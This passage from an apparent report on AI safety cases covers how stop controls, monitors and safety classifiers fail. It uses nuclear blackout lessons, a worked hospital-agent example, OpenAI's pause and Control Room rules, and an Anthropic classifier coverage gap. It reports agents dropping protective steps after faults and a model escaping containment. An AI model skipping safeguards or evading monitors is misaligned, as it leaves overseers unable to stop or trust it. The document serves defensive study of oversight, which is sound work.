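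Each plant's coping time depended on how many emergency generators it had, how reliable they were, how often the plant was likely to lose grid power, and how long the grid would probably take to come back. The NRC's guidance gave coping times from 2 to 16 hours, and most plants had to cope for 4 or 8. The guidance made an infrastructure assumption explicit and put a number on it, which most AI safety documents don't do.

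The number was based largely on experience of ordinary grid failures and unreliable generators, so it relied on power returning within hours. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency generators started as designed, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of them. Grid power didn't reach any of the damaged reactors for about nine days, and three of them melted down. Longer-lasting batteries would not have helped at Units 1 and 2, because the tsunami flooded the batteries there too.

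A fail-closed design made things worse at Unit 1, which had a cooling system that could run without pumps. As a sensible precaution against leaks, the system's valves would close if the circuit that detected broken pipes lost power. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded that the flood cut this power, which closed the valves when the reactor badly needed cooling. Managers at the plant believed for hours that the system was still working.

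After the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force recommended that plants be able to cope with a loss of power for at least eight hours using installed equipment, and for 72 hours using extra equipment and procedures, by which time supplies should arrive from elsewhere. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to plan for an indefinite loss of power in three phases. Plants first use installed equipment, then portable equipment kept on site, and finally equipment brought in from outside. Each phase has to last long enough for staff to get the next one running.

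The hospital can copy this structure. Holding replies can start automatically, and the switch to appointment questions comes half an hour later. Within four hours of the failure, the hospital needs an arrangement it can sustain indefinitely, such as a backup checker that uses a different model and runs in another region. The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours, and Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19 days, so a four-hour stopgap alone would not have been enough in either case.

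### How often anything stops an AI that is doing harm

Perez analyzed 1,213 of about 1,400 recorded incidents in which AI caused harm. In about four out of five, nothing stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, the technical means of stopping it was usually missing for physical harms and for AI agents, while the legal or institutional authority was usually missing for informational, economic and societal harms.

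The figure doesn't show that stop controls fail 80% of the time, because incident collections are much less likely to include harm that someone prevented by stopping an AI early, and many of the systems may have had no stop control. Two language models classified the incidents independently, following a protocol fixed in advance, so the exact share also depends on how well they interpreted short accounts of them. The finding is still a good reason to doubt a safety case that assumes somebody will step in.

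A working control may also go unused. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, but nobody was specifically responsible for doing so. People passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing it, and the man died ten days later.

### OpenAI's 30-minute and 35-second rules

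OpenAI introduced two rules in 2026 that cover different parts of the problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what happens when monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, for example by getting unauthorized access to a system. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

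This rightly makes a pause the default when there is uncertainty, but people have to carry it out. If all three teams miss the page, the 30 minutes can pass without anything stopping. The rule also requires a working paging service, staff who can read the evidence quickly, and a clear decision-maker if the teams disagree. OpenAI separately aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, so an agent could keep running for an hour before the pause even if everyone meets their targets.

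A pause also needs a working stop mechanism. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed in a September incident at OpenAI, so a run continued for about two and a half hours after staff acknowledged the alert.

In November OpenAI described *Control Room*, a central system that can stop any frontier research job. OpenAI promises that model output will halt within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. OpenAI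 is trying to shorten the delay.

Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. OpenAI can probably accept this because interrupting a research job mostly wastes time and money and doesn't delay anyone's medical care.

The 35 seconds start only after a person, or a monitoring model with the power to pause jobs, has decided to intervene. The promise also depends on the monitor identifying the right job and on every copy of the model checking permissions. Refusing further output may not undo what the model has already started. For example, a program that an agent launched ten minutes earlier could keep running without calling the model again.

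OpenAI has automated at least one decision. Its research jobs now stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as reported in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This removes the wait for a person to act, but stopping the job still depends on the monitor detecting the connection.

Control Room covers research jobs, so none of this directly protects the hospital. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model and handling emergencies. A customer should therefore not cite the 35-second halt in a safety case for a model it rents.

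### Permissions that run out and stops that need no network

A stop command can't reach the agent if the network fails. An expiring permission lets the agent act only for a short period and must be renewed repeatedly. If the renewals stop for any reason, including a network failure, the agent stops when its permission expires.

The hospital's patient messaging system could accept the agent's replies only while the agent held a permission that lasted five minutes. The hospital would renew the permission every minute, as long as the checker was returning verdicts, the nurses' screens were receiving messages and the duty manager had not pressed stop. If the hospital's internet connection dropped, the agent could send at most 50 replies before the permission expired, of which the checker would normally flag two or three.

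A shorter permission would reduce that number but cause more unnecessary interruptions. With a two-minute permission, two late renewals in a row might stop replies to every patient. The hospital also has to make sure that renewals depend on real checks. A program that renews the permission every minute without checking anything would keep the agent running during the failures the permission is meant to guard against.

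When the permission expires, the agent should no longer be able to reply to messages but should keep sorting them, because a complete stop would do more harm. The messaging system has to enforce the expiry and show patients the phone number, so it should not depend on the cloud region that runs the checker.

A local stop control works without a network, so it has to be next to whatever carries out the action, which may be far from the person in charge. A button on each RobotCorp robot that cuts power to its motors would work even if the company's whole network were down. A button on the hospital's wall can't do the same for an agent running in a data centre hundreds of miles away, because the button's signal would still need a network. For that agent, the closest equivalent is a check inside the messaging system, which its replies have to pass through.

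Neither method can recall what the agent has already sent outside the hospital. If the agent has sent a prescription request to a pharmacy, the pharmacy's AI agent may act on it after the hospital's agent has stopped. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The hospital would need an agreement with the pharmacy about how to cancel requests, including by phone.

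### Whether people can take over

Many safety cases end with a person taking control. The hospital cannot rely on this alone, because reading all 600 messages an hour would take 40 nurses and it has three. Even if the agent kept answering appointment questions, reading the rest would take 16 nurses.

The people who are available may also be out of practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

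A six-point fall is large for such a short time, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Because this is a single study of one task, the size of the fall is not a sound basis for predicting how nurses will perform.

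Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying levels of automation. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing instrument failures.

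If nurses are similar, they will still know how to call a patient with chest pain, but they may be slower to find that patient among hundreds of unsorted messages, a task the agent has taken over. The hospital could have each nurse sort a batch of ordinary messages by hand every week and compare the results with the agent's. This would show how fast its nurses can currently work without the agent, but the hospital would need extra cover for the time taken away from flagged messages.

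### The hospital's degraded modes

The hospital sets its limits using the same invented figures, and it will accept at most 1.2 urgent patients an hour waiting too long. For a shortage of nurses or a surge in flagged messages, the limit is reached when a newly flagged message will wait 30 minutes. Someone still has to prove that each fallback works before the hospital relies on it.

| Support lost | What the agent does | What people do | How long this is acceptable | What it newly assumes |
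|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking model | Sorts messages and holds replies; after 30 minutes, answers appointment questions | Nurses take the messages ranked most urgent; the digital services manager starts the backup checker | Just under 4 hours | Enough staff answer the urgent phone line |
| Two of the three nurses | Answers only appointment questions | The nurse manager calls in relief nurses | About 30 minutes | Relief nurses live close enough to arrive in time, or can work from home |
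| Enough nurses for a surge of 90 flagged messages an hour | Puts the most urgent flagged messages first | The fourth nurse starts work, and the nurse manager finds two more | About 30 minutes | The agent's ranking is reliable for the problems causing the surge |
| Hospital's network or power | Loses permission to reply within 5 minutes; keeps sorting | Nurses read urgent messages on mobile phones | About 1.7 hours with mobile coverage; no time at all without it | Phones are charged and local masts have power |
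| Route for the stop command | Loses permission to reply within 5 minutes | The duty manager cancels the renewals, by phone if necessary | About 1.7 hours | The messaging system enforces the expiry |
| The agent itself, through an outage or a government order | Nothing | Nurses read what they can; managers ask other hospitals for help and start a backup agent on a different model | No time at all, since 2.2 urgent patients an hour already exceeds the limit | The backup is ready to start, and its supplier has room for 600 messages an hour |

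## Testing the system with supports removed

Every row in the hospital's table of degraded modes is still a prediction. The patient messaging system should stop accepting the agent's replies within five minutes of a network failure, but nobody has disconnected the network to check that it does. In a degraded-mode test, someone deliberately removes, slows or overloads a support and records what happens.

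### Running a test

1. Choose an assumption from the register, starting with load-bearing ones that have little evidence.
2. Write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees a result.
3. Limit the possible damage by deciding which messages the test may touch, who can end it, and what reading obliges them to.
4. Remove or slow the support.
5. Measure until the system reaches a safe state.
6. Restore the support and watch the recovery.
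7. Revise the safety case.

A test is useful only if a faulty system would fail it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an AI agent may take each action and records the decision. Shaw first defined five properties of a complete record. One is that every decision the agent's software receives appears in the record exactly once. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network breaks and full storage, no decision that reached the agent's software was missing from the record.

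Shaw also tested a deliberately weakened version, in which a database crash could erase the newest entries. The test found seven lost decisions over five runs, even though the record's own integrity check passed every time. Without that control, a result of "none missing" could have meant either that the record was complete or that the test couldn't detect gaps. The hospital could do the same by setting the agent's permission never to expire and confirming that its test reports a failure.

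Testers also need to use the settings that the deployed system will use. The service Shaw tested lets actions go ahead by default when it can't respond, so the results for blocked actions apply only to customers who have changed that setting.

A pass goes into the register as evidence, with the date and the versions tested. After a failure, the hospital has to fix the problem, add a fallback or narrow its safety claim, and then test again.

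### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through what they would do in a failure. It can reveal missing plans and out-of-date phone numbers, but not slow software.

Much of the benefit of such a test comes from preparing for it. University Hospital Ulm in Germany spent eight months reviewing what depended on its computers before an outage exercise in 2022, as Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) describe in *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken*. The share of its units with a plan for a computer outage rose from 1.7% to 86.7% by the time of the exercise. Staff learned that the digital phone system would fail along with the computers, but that about 170 emergency phones run by an outside company would keep working. The building controls were also independent of the hospital's network, although the hospital was planning to move them onto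 it. Pfenninger and colleagues considered the review more important than the exercise.

In software fault injection, a program replaces a support and returns errors, delays or wrong answers. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists tools that lose, delay, duplicate or corrupt network traffic, and newer ones that alter the responses an AI agent receives. The hospital could replay last month's busiest hour to a copy of its agent with the checker switched off. This puts no patients at risk and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show what nurses would do.

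A drill also involves real staff. The hospital in Ulm simulated a 72-hour outage in three hours, and only one or two people in each area knew the plan. It concluded that departments would fall to between a quarter and a third of normal capacity. The blood bank, which still worked mainly on paper, coped best. Three hours is too short for staff to become exhausted, so a real outage could go worse. Some drills also need outside organisations, which is why San Francisco wanted joint exercises with driverless-car companies.

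The most realistic test is a controlled outage of the live system. Software engineers call this chaos engineering. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes it as deliberately introducing faults to find weaknesses before they cause failures in normal use. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a well-known early tool, shut down parts of the company's service at random.

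A planned outage for maintenance can provide similar evidence. Severance Hospital in Seoul switched off its main information system for 90 minutes to upgrade it. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how a substitute prescribing system performed during the outage. Nurses took about 8 minutes on average to confirm a prescription, and staff took nearly 19 minutes to complete one. But there were only 22 prescriptions, because the hospital had chosen 2 am on a Sunday to keep the risk low, so these figures are weak evidence of how the substitute would perform on a Monday morning.

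The hospital group could limit a live test by size as well as by time. Withholding the checker's verdicts from 2% of messages would affect 12 messages an hour. The nurses have spare capacity for 15, so they could read all 12 themselves.

### What to measure

- **Time until someone notices.** The clock starts when the support fails, not when the first alarm sounds.
- **Unprotected actions.** A five-minute gap could mean 50 unchecked replies.
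- **The queue.** The age of the oldest message matters more than the number waiting, because the hospital's limit is 30 minutes.
- **Time to a safe state.** This ends when the last unprotected reply has gone out, which may be some time after a manager orders a stop.
- **Errors during recovery.** These include lost messages, duplicate replies and advice that is now out of date.

Testers can easily miss problems that appear after a support is restored if they stop observing as soon as it comes back. If the agent holds every reply for half an hour while the checker is down, 300 replies will be waiting when the checker returns. It would normally flag about 15 of them, enough to take up the nurses' spare capacity for an hour.

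Records can also conflict after an outage. When Shaw slowed the permission service, 65 actions were recorded twice because the agent's software timed out and made its own entry while the service was still making one. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* warns that moving between paper and computer records during downtime increases the risk of mixing up patients' identities, and recommends a structured check of the records afterwards. At the hospital, a nurse might phone a patient during the outage, and the agent might later release a held reply with different advice.

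### Slow, blind and combined failures

Partial failures can be harder to diagnose than complete ones. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues reported at the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019) that during an eight-hour computer outage in a London intensive care unit, patchy network loss was one reason staff took longer to work out whether the network or the main server had failed.

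A monitor may be fast enough on average but too slow on some calls. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports load tests of a safety filter for AI agents that was meant to answer within 100 milliseconds. Nine in ten calls met that limit at every load tested, but the slowest 1% exceeded it when the load reached 30 requests a second. The hospital should test its checker at the busiest hour's load and check how long the slowest verdicts take.

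A monitor can also respond on time but give wrong information. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, put 20 nurses in a simulated ward where actors played the patients. They made one monitor after another show dangerously low blood pressure, although the patients said they felt fine. No nurse rejected the readings until all six monitors were sounding alarms, and then 12 did. Of the other eight, four became uncertain or frustrated and took no further action, and four gave treatment that would have harmed real patients.

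Those monitors raised false alarms. A checker that labels every message "no problem" would probably be harder to catch, because there would be no false alarms to investigate. The hospital's register has a warning sign for this, but it triggers only after two hours of unusual flag rates. By then the checker would have missed about 60 messages that needed a nurse. An alarm after ten minutes without a flag would be quicker, but at 30 flags an hour it would go off by chance about once every five hours.

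A better method is to send an urgent message from an invented patient every ten minutes. The register already includes a regular test message to check the route to the nurses' screens. If that message joins the route after the checker, it will keep arriving on time even when the checker misses every urgent message, so it needs to enter where patients' messages do. The hospital allows seven minutes for a verdict and delivery, so the test would reveal a failed checker within 17 minutes.

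Some failures also need testing together. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes a test called Compound Chaos, which can halt AI agents and corrupt their instructions and messages in the same run. But it draws each kind of fault independently, so it leaves out common-cause failures. The hospital would learn more by listing everything in its cloud region and removing all of it at once.

### How AI agents respond to injected faults

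*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did research tasks and handled airline customers' requests while a program injected faults into 20% of their calls to tools and services. The faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits, network errors, and incomplete, malformed or empty responses. Most models did nearly as well as without faults, and the researchers concluded that models handle technical failures gracefully.

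These faults were mild, though. The published procedure retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only 10.5% of the injected faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, would reach the agent. Rabanser and colleagues also excluded availability from their study because it depends on the infrastructure that serves the model. Their result is reassuring about brief glitches but provides little evidence about a support that stays down.

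Permanent faults did much more damage in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers based their faults on problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects, and 91% of the faults were permanent. They tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model was no more resilient than the smaller one. Public bug reports probably overrepresent permanent faults, so the researchers call the experiment a stress test.

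The agents in that study still finished more than 90% of their runs, but often with poor answers. An operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) compared faults that agents can see with faults they can't. They ran five agents, built on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini models, through 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the worst 77. On average, agents passed at least 8 in 10 scenarios with visible faults such as timeouts and refused permissions, but only about half of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data.

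Agents had the most trouble with empty results, which they tended to read as "nothing found". At the hospital, a failed search of the allergy records could lead the agent to tell a patient that no allergies are on file. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 30% to 100%, but no fix helped much with stale data.

A tool can also report success when it has changed nothing, much as the hospital's console might display "stopped" while the agent is still running. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included this fault in 1,191 runs with five agent configurations. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and saw contrary evidence at some point, but in 27 of those it saw the evidence only after first using the information. An agent that ignores evidence needs a different fix from one that checks too late, so test logs should preserve the order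 of events to show testers when the agent saw the evidence.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to safety cases, which broke the safeguards themselves. Seven OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba models were given tasks that required a protective step first, such as backing up a file, scanning a document or checking access rights. The agent met a fault and then went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs with faults aimed at those steps, and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed its task, so anyone looking only at the outcome would have seen a success.

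Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but mainly because it had skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. Across all seven models, a third of runs with no injected faults also lost protection.

Ma and colleagues then added a gate outside the agent that blocked any action whose protection was missing. They saw no loss of protection in 576 scheduled runs with the gate, compared with 97 losses in the runs without it. But with faults present, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks when the gate just blocked actions, compared with 21 of 33 when the gate also reported what was missing and how to recover. This supports putting the hospital's check in the messaging system instead of relying on the agent's instructions. It also suggests counting a task as successful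 only if the agent finished it with its protections in place.

Many of these models are small or old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what a newer agent would do. The hospital has to test its own agent and retest it whenever the model changes.

### The hospital's test plan

The hospital starts with recorded messages and a copy of the system, and moves to live messages only after the copy passes.

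| Support lost | Test | Pass criteria | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker stops | Block its verdicts in 60 recorded hours, then for 2% of live messages | Warning within 2 minutes; replies held within 5 minutes; no more than 50 unchecked replies at full volume | Nurses read all the live messages affected |
| Checker slows down | Delay every verdict by six minutes | No reply leaves before its verdict; warning at 3 minutes | Copy only |
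| Checker goes blind | Replace every verdict with "no problem" | A missing test message sets off an alarm within 17 minutes | Copy only |
| Stop command fails | Report "stopped" but leave the agent running | Duty manager notices within 1 minute and cancels the permission; replies end within 5 more minutes | Replies go to a test inbox |
| Two nurses absent | Unannounced drill with invented messages at a random hour | Relief nurses start within 20 minutes of the queue alarm; no message waits more than 30 minutes | The two "absent" nurses keep reading real messages |
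| Whole cloud region | Block the checker, alert service and host login together | Replies end within 5 minutes; backup checker runs within 3.5 hours | Tabletop exercise first, then copy only |

The fifth test needs an extra nurse to help with real messages throughout the drill, because the two who keep reading them have no capacity to spare. The hospital should book this nurse without telling the staff taking part.

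### What a pass shows

If the system passes all 60 trials in the first test, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 5%. This is because, if the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of 60 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%.

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
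| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 60 would raise the bound to about 8%. The bound also applies only after the support has failed. If the hospital loses its checker ten times a year, a fallback that fails 5% of the time would still fail about once every two years.

The trials have to be independent. Replaying the same recorded hour 60 times adds little after the first few replays. Shaw's experiment involved 155,946 requests, but requests in the same run shared a fault, and Shaw repeated each fault only five times. Counting each run as one trial gives an upper bound of 45% for any single fault. That bound is too pessimistic on its own, because the service saves each decision before sending it, which is also a reason to expect complete records.

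The trials also have to represent the conditions the system will face. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a failure rate has a clear meaning only for a defined range of demands, and general-purpose agents don't have one. The hospital's agent has a narrower job, so its testers can draw hours at random from a full year of messages, including nights, holidays and the worst day of the flu season. Even then, the result won't cover an emergency unlike anything in that year.

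Drills are too expensive to repeat 60 times, and two successful ones prove almost nothing about the failure rate. The main reason to hold drills is therefore to find problems.

### Objections to testing

Removing a safeguard from a live system could harm someone, so testers should find most faults on a copy, limit the live test to a few messages and give one person the authority to end it. At the hospital, skipping live tests would leave staff to discover the remaining faults during a real outage, possibly at the busiest time. Some systems, however, should never be tested live. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers should switch off its classifiers only on an isolated copy and use harmless stand-in requests.

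Staff will also do better if they have rehearsed than if the test surprises them. Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues (2022), in *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, ran two exercises at each of four Swiss hospitals. Staff carried out 69% of the expected actions in the first and 84% in the second, and the time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The improvement may reflect better preparedness, since three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans after the first exercise, but some of it may come from familiarity with exercises.

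A perfect score can be misleading. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-hospital drill in South Korea in which 60 staff completed all seven patient scenarios. The same 60 people had taken part in outage training the year before, and the scenario assumed that the network and internal communications still worked, which would itself belong in an assumption register.

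People may also ignore the plan they rehearsed. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) report in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* that during a real three-week failure of an English hospital's laboratory system, staff had formal guidance but relied mainly on informal workarounds. The hospital group should use announced drills for training and take its evidence from unannounced drills that include a mix of new, temporary and night staff.

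Finally, a vendor may forbid customers from causing outages. The hospital can usually simulate one on its own side of the connection by blocking or delaying the checker's verdicts as they arrive, without touching the vendor's servers. Iannillo and colleagues built a program that similarly sits between an agent and its tools and changes the responses on the way, so neither needs altering. Such a test shows how well the hospital's system works when the vendor fails, but the hospital needs the vendor's own test results to learn how often the vendor will fail and whether its backups work.

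## Checking the assumptions after deployment

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. Suppose the hospital group's agent goes live with 600 messages an hour and traffic then grows by 3% a month. The checker will flag 40 messages an hour after about ten months, and more than the 45 that three nurses can handle after 14 months. No single month's rise would alarm anyone, and the slow drift that FRAM is used to find usually happens this way.

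Staff changes can go unnoticed too. A nurse who has left may still be on the on-call list, and a manager who changes jobs may hand over the budget but not responsibility for their four assumptions.

Vendors also change safeguards, often for good reasons. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for its Fable 5 model after launch so that it would block fewer harmless requests, and verified that it still generally caught harmful ones. But a customer whose safety case cites test results from launch is now relying on tests of a classifier that has since been replaced. A vendor can also lose a model altogether, as happened in June 2026.

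A new route around a safeguard is harder to spot than any of these. Suppose the hospital lets patients send text messages, and a contractor connects the texts straight to the agent. The checker still works and the nurses are all at their desks, but no text ever reaches the checker.

### Eleven months without classifiers at Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

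The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of the requests that the classifiers would have flagged. The only way to find them later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic's plans had allowed for some users to bypass the classifiers. In an October 2024 plan, it called its vetting of these users a "compensating control" for the weaker safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has also written that it vets them manually, checking whether the organisation is legitimate and how it protects information. The contractors got the exemption without that vetting. Outside vendors had screened them, and Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the kind of attacker in its less demanding weapons scenario, which covers known weapons, not new ones. It thinks such an attacker could probably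 have got a job at a vendor.

So two infrastructure assumptions were false at once: that every outside request passed through a classifier, and that Anthropic had vetted everyone who was exempt.

Afterwards Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
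|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

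That conclusion seems reasonable, but it is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. A red-teaming job would have been the best cover for someone with bad intentions, because red-teamers were expected to ask for dangerous information. If ten of the 378 transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 recognizing harmful requests and on Anthropic having kept the transcripts.

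Some protection remained because the vendors had done some screening, any refusals the models had learned in training did not depend on the setting, and making a weapon takes much more than a conversation. But Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers, and all were affected. Access controls were weak, the real-time classifiers were off, and slower monitoring and the rapid response to jailbreaks received no flags from the classifiers. A safety case that treated the four layers as independent would have missed their shared dependence on one setting.

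Anthropic published its February risk report before the gap was closed. It now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it rates the February risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low" instead of "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the misalignment rating also rose from "very low" to "low" in August, but because of an unrelated series of cybersecurity incidents. In Anthropic's original text, the account of the gap is in section 4.5.8.2.2 and the revised rating is in 4.6.1, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the AI commentator thezvi.

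Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report supports this by describing how filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

### Missing coverage and outages

Anthropic's classifiers could have been working perfectly throughout the gap, because the contractors' traffic never went through them. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the gap an "eleven-month classifier outage", but "outage" is the wrong word because it means that a safeguard stopped working. A status page would have shown nothing wrong, and a fail-closed design wouldn't have helped either, because the software was following an instruction to skip the classifiers.

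An audit should still treat the two alike, because in both cases the AI answers unscreened requests. It can measure both by coverage, the share of exchanges that the safeguard screened. The hospital's agent handles about 438,000 messages a month. The table compares a two-hour checker outage, during which the agent keeps replying, and a text-message route through which 2% of messages bypass the checker.

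| | Unchecked messages in a month | Checker's availability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour outage | 1,200 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Text messages bypass the checker | 8,760 | 100% | 98% |

The second problem is seven times as large, but the checker's reported availability would still be 100%. The gap would also continue every month until somebody looked. An engineer can end an outage by restarting something, but fixing a coverage gap still leaves a backlog of past messages to review.

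### Checks that run every day

The hospital can watch for these problems with four checks. For each check, it needs to decide in advance what counts as a bad result and who has to act on it.

| Signal | Threshold | Response | Deadline | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker's heartbeat, sent every minute | None for 2 minutes | Renewals of the agent's permission stop, so it holds its replies | Replies end within 5 minutes of the failure | Digital services manager |
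| An urgent message from an invented patient, every 10 minutes | Not on the nurses' screens after 7 minutes | Duty manager cancels the renewals | Replies end within 5 minutes of the alarm | Nurse manager |
| Replies sent in the last 10 minutes, matched with the checker's verdicts | One reply without a verdict | Block the route it came by; a nurse reads every unchecked message | Route blocked in 15 minutes; messages read in 30 | Network manager |
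| Weekly list of people and channels exempt from the checker | One that nobody has approved | End the exemption | One working day | Contracts manager |

Each check misses something that another can find.

| Problem | Heartbeat | Invented patient | Matching replies with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker has crashed | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if the agent keeps replying |
| Checker calls everything routine | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it, because every reply has a verdict |
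| Text messages bypass the checker | Misses it | Finds it only if the invented patient also sends texts | Finds it |
| Nurses have stopped reading flagged messages | Misses it | Finds it only if a nurse has to respond | Misses it |

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a program is still running. Like the renewals of the agent's permission, it should depend on real work. For example, the checker could judge a short sample message every minute and send the result as its heartbeat.

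The test also has to follow the invented patient's messages all the way to the nurses' screens, because a test that ends earlier would miss real problems discarded at a later stage. thezvi notes that the filtering stage in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two of the company's evaluations, also discarded most of the real problems.

Test messages also take up nurses' time. Six extra messages an hour would raise the average wait from about 1.8 minutes to 4.3, by the same queueing formula. The software should therefore record most test messages as they reach the screens and then remove them. It could leave one per shift, at a random time, for a nurse to deal with.

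Catching an obviously urgent message, such as one about crushing chest pain, shows only that the checker hasn't failed completely. To detect a gradual decline, the hospital could use test messages that are harder to recognize as urgent. Suppose the checker normally catches 95% of them and the hospital sends 144 a day. It would miss about 7 on an average day. An alarm set at 15 misses in a day would go off by chance about twice a year, but if the catch rate fell to 85%, it would go off on about 95% of days.

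Matching replies with classifier verdicts is the check most likely to have caught Anthropic's gap, because none of the roughly 400,000 exchanges that the contractors generated each day would have had a verdict. The hospital should match individual messages, since totals can agree by accident when a retry is counted twice. Its list of replies has to come from a system that every reply passes through, such as the patient messaging system. If the setting that turns off a safeguard can also turn off the record of replies, both lists will be missing the same messages.

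This check could still have missed the gap if Anthropic had excluded "internal use" from the comparison as a known exception. The weekly list of exemptions is meant to catch such exceptions. An internal exemption covering 50,000 outside contractors would have been hard to overlook on a list that gave the number of people each exemption covered.

The hospital can also prevent some gaps by having the messaging system block any reply that has no verdict attached. A badly connected text-message service would then fail in the first hour, because patients would get no answers. Anthropic is building similar controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The hospital should still keep matching replies with verdicts, because someone may later turn the block off.

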